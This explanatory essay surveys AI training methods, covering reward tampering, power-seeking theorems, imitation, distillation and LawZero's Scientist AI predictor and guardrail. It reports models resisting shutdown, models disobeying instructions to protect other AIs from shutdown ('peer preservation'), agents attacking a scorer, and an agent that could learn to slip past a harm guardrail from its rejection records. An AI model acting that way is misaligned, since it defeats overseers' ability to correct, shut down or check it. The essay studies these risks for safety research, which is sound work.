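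A numerical example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a day for 1,000 days, or 800 in total. An agent that tests the camera on the first day gets 1,000 if the signal is the goal. If it isn't, the agent loses one day's reward and ends with 799.2. Testing is therefore worthwhile even if the agent thinks there is only a 0.4% chance that the signal is the goal. But if a failed test means permanent shutdown, the agent ends with nothing when the signal isn't the goal, so testing is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% sure that the signal is the goal.

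The first premise is open to Turner's objection that training by reward doesn't usually produce a system that wants reward. The argument applies most directly to an agent built to plan for reward, such as MuZero, and less directly to a language model, which normally doesn't see its reward while it works. The experiments on reward-seeking make the argument more relevant to language models, because one model in them acted on its beliefs about graders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried hard to influence a scorer, but nothing suggests that they wanted lasting control of it.

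Cohen and his colleagues discuss several remedies, including short planning horizons and imitation of people, along with their doubts about each. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), favours an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it takes seriously. In the example, that agent compares 799.2 with 800 and leaves the camera alone. The same caution would also deter it from many useful experiments. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead treat reward as evidence about what people value, and forbid actions that would spoil that evidence. The agent's beliefs determine which actions are forbidden, so the designers don't have to list every form of tampering, but the rule is only as reliable as those beliefs.

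### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues gave a more general reason for concern in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. If the rewards for these four outcomes are assigned at random, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy therefore enters the hallway for three out of four reward functions, and with 99 rooms it would do so for 99 out of 100. The paper's theorems extend this result to any environment with certain symmetries. For most reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the distant future does best by keeping more options available, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

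However, designers don't choose rewards at random. They can choose one of the minority that favour shutdown, such as a reward for shutting down on request. The theorems also describe perfect policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner has since said that his earlier work wrongly treated a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it. Even if a trained system does have goals, the theorems don't show which ones training will produce, and what holds for most reward functions may be a poor guide to them.

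## Training with less reward or none

Most of the dangers in the last section arise when an agent tries to increase its reward, so some researchers prefer to train systems with less reward or none. A system can instead copy an expert, learn from a stronger model, learn from written criticism, or learn only to predict.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, each example pairs a situation with the action an expert took, and training makes that action more probable. Developers of language models call this supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, and the model learns to predict them token by token, the same way it learned to predict text in pretraining.

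Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used imitation in the late 1980s to train ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. Good drivers stay in their lane, so his recordings contained almost no examples of returning to it after drifting out. He had to create some by shifting the images sideways and adjusting the steering to match.

Without such examples, small errors compound. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1 step in 1,000 while it is on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it will get about 4.9 steps wrong in a journey of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a journey of 200. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.1 and 0.2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. The following year, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed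 a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner drives and the expert records the right action for each situation the learner gets into. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, but the expert has to stay available throughout training.

A language model has the same problem when it makes a mistake early in a long answer, because the experts' answers rarely show how to continue from one. Imitation can also teach a model to make things up. John Schulman pointed out in a 2023 talk that this happens when the model is trained on an expert's answer containing a fact it doesn't know.

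### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the expert is another model, which can keep generating examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while the same starting model scored 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

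Copying finished answers still leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token in it:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, the score is +1.4. An answer of 12,000 tokens gets 12,000 scores, compared with one under GRPO, so training can penalize a mistaken step where it occurs, even when the final answer is correct.

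Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with reinforcement learning in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher model's finished answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
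| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computing, though the table doesn't count the computing used to train the teacher, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on a skill with little computing once some model has it, but a company whose model is already the best has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

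A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those lists, and it named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. Malicious tendencies also spread through lists of numbers, so a student trained without reward can still inherit behaviour that its teacher learned through reward.

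### Feedback in words

A program that fails a test usually produces an error message explaining what went wrong. GRPO uses only the fact that the program failed. Other methods have a language model read the message and write down what to do differently, which is closer to how Karpathy said a person would review their own work.

GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model attempts a few problems, then a language model reads the record of each attempt and any comments from the checker, and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps them if the scores improve. The team compared GEPA with GRPO on four tasks, using the same 8-billion-parameter model and allowing GRPO 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA averaged 61.3 and GRPO 51.1, and GEPA used as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts. On questions that required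 combining facts from several articles, the untrained system scored 42.3, GRPO 43.3 and GEPA 62.3.

GRPO hardly improved on that task, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap. GEPA also still depends on reward, because it uses scores to choose which instructions to keep. A page of advice can include a reminder to check sources, but it can't hold the thousands of small adjustments that make up a new skill. In 2026 Jonas Hübotter and colleagues proposed a way to move such lessons into the weights. The model rereads its failed attempt together with the error message and revises its probabilities for each token. Distillation then uses these revised probabilities as the teacher's.

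### Bengio's diagnosis

In each of these methods, the standard of good behaviour comes from people, or from a model trained on what people wrote. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks relying on such a standard is dangerous in itself.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that training by reward and training by imitation both give systems goals that nobody chose. Rewarded systems learn to please their judges or exploit the scoring, and may come to seek power or self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. Systems that imitate people can pick up human drives directly, including the drive to survive.

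In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave "peer preservation" as evidence that imitation is part of the problem. In some experiments, AI models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. Bengio finds this hard to explain as a way of getting reward, but the models could be imitating people, who often protect others like themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) also suggests imitation as a possible cause. Reward might still explain the behaviour, since a model rewarded for being considerate to users might extend the same consideration to other AIs. But if Bengio is right, removing the reward would leave part of the problem in place, because pretraining alone could instil unwanted drives.

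He objects that nobody can show the companies' current fixes will work, though he doesn't claim to know they will fail. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop an alternative he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor returns 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

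The predictor learns from roughly the same text as a language model, but a program first sorts it into two forms. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a certain person said something at a certain time and place. So "the Earth is flat" would go in as something a person wrote, not as a fact.

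The predictor is then trained to explain these records. For each communication act, it also estimates whether the underlying claim is true, and a component called the Explainer proposes other reasons why the person might have said it. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a preference for simple explanations and adjusting it to fit the data.

For example, suppose a claim about a new drug starts with a 20% chance of being true. The drug's salesman would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. After he makes it, the probability is

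0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22

His claim is weak evidence, because someone in his job would be almost as likely to make it if it were false. If an independent laboratory would make the same claim 90% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the laboratory's statement alone would raise the probability that the claim is true to 0.82.

A user can then ask about the drug in the form reserved for facts and get an estimate of what is true, whereas a language model would give what a person might say. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

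An accurate predictor might still act to make its predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the match. To prevent this, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a predictor because of what happens after someone uses its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and events that its own answers bring about can't affect that round of training. It can still forecast the effects of its answers when asked. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

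### The guardrail

The predictor's first job would be to check the actions of other AI systems, and its own answers. Before an answer goes out, the surrounding program asks how likely some specified harm is if it releases the answer, and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The program withholds the answer if

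log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, the difference is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and any sensible threshold would block the answer. A threshold of 1 would not be sensible, because it would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 50%, a difference of only 0.85.

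People can describe harm in ordinary language instead of defining it mathematically, because the predictor can account for several interpretations of the description. But someone still has to choose the description, and the predictor won't check for harms it leaves out.

### What LawZero has proved

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

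chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

The proof takes a few lines, but the result is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 crucial turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, but it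 is misleading even for that, because a neural network's errors are rarely independent. One flaw, such as underestimating slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors.

The paper argues that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and so doesn't systematically favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but the paper acknowledges that failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

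| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal predictor does not favour one outcome over another that its starting assumptions treat as equivalent | Proved |
| A trained predictor will rarely be highly confident where the ideal one is not | Proved, if training brings it close to the ideal |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if training multiplies the dangerous share by no more than C |
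| C and R are small | Argued, not proved |
| With enough training, the predictor and its guardrail are safe | Follows if the predictor approaches the ideal and the ideal's own guardrail is good enough |
| An agent built from the predictor is safe | Left to future work |

The guarantees cover only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals. They don't cover misuse by people, interactions between several predictors, or mistakes caused by missing data. For example, an honest predictor can approve something dangerous if its data contained no evidence of the danger.

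### What exists so far

By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mainly a theory and a research programme. The July 2026 paper specifies what the sorting of text has to achieve but doesn't include a finished method for it. According to Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, LawZero is pursuing two kinds of experiment. In one, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it fine-tunes existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees.

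LawZero began with tens of millions of dollars from donors. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from Canada and Germany for staff and computers, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A full-scale model would cost billions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

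### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action most likely to succeed. Critics raised this as a danger, but Bengio now plans to build such an agent himself because companies want agents. His would use estimates of both success and harm. With a 5% limit on the chance of harm, it would choose an action with a 70% chance of success and a 1% chance of harm over one with a 90% chance of success and a 20% chance of harm.

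An agent that searches for good actions can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that get through. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his design avoids this because one network would both search for actions and check them for harm. Developers could train it to avoid actions for which its estimates of harm are uncertain, and the system could reject such actions. This should help when the network's wrong estimates have high uncertainty, but not when they have high confidence.

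He also said that the same mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The July paper doesn't show this, because its argument relies on the predictor not choosing its outputs for their effects, while an agent is useful because it chooses actions for their results. People could at least inspect the agent's goals, which would be written openly in the surrounding program, but they could also change them. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to look after itself.

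### Will it tell what it knows?

A network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* says that the predictor's answers may omit some of this knowledge but won't contradict it, so people can trust the predictor when it is confident. In a guardrail, though, an omission can be as harmful as a false answer, because a dangerous action goes ahead if the network has detected the danger but its estimate of harm doesn't reflect it.

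The Explainer is meant to reduce this risk by stating reasons in sentences whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the network can't express in words may still be hidden.

The tags could fail too. On subjects such as psychology and politics, nearly all the data consists of people's claims, so the predictor might learn that "X is true" means little more than "people would say X". It also has to model people's drives to predict what they write, and the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a small amount of further training can bring out a character that a model learned from text. LawZero is betting that questions about facts will never bring one out. The paper suggests testing this by rephrasing and translating questions, and by checking whether answers about facts differ from answers about what people say. These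 tests are practical even with small models, and would probably reveal more at this stage than further theorems.

### Could it compete?

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin also reports critics' objections that Scientist AI may be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it could come too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replied that it can use the same networks and hardware as existing models, and that a system that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in it, then, Bengio said they hadn't seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to try a different approach.

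An older objection applies even if the predictor works well. Gwern argued in a 2016 essay that agents will beat systems that only give advice, because people are slow to act on advice and because an agent can choose what to learn from next. Bengio and colleagues answer the second point in their 2025 paper by proposing to use a predictor's uncertainty to design experiments, without any reinforcement learning. The first point matters less for a predictor used as a guardrail, because it competes only with other guardrails. The guardrail could still roughly double the computing needed if it had to be as capable as the agent it checks, though Bengio thinks a specialist in predicting harm could be smaller.

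### The case for keeping reward

Reward can lead a system to solutions that no person or teacher has found. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the multiplication of two grids of numbers as a game in which fewer steps earned a better score. For four-by-four grids in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications. The previous best, from 1969, needed 49. A system trained to imitate would have had no example of such a method to copy. A system trained to predict might recognise the method as correct, but something would still have to search for it.

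Reward also trains a system in situations it reaches by itself, so it gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested how well these skills transfer in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Their model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The gain was small, and reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning had taught the model the answer format.

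Reward can teach good habits as well as bad ones. In its beneficial-trait experiments, OpenAI used reward to reinforce honesty and care. Developers who gave up reward would avoid its risks but lose this way of reinforcing good traits.

LawZero's near-term plan doesn't require other companies to give up training agents with reward, since its guardrail would check those agents. But Bengio warns that an agent trained separately could learn to get past the guardrail, especially if it learned from a record of what the guardrail had rejected. Developers would therefore have to keep the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training, even though they would be convenient examples of what not to do.
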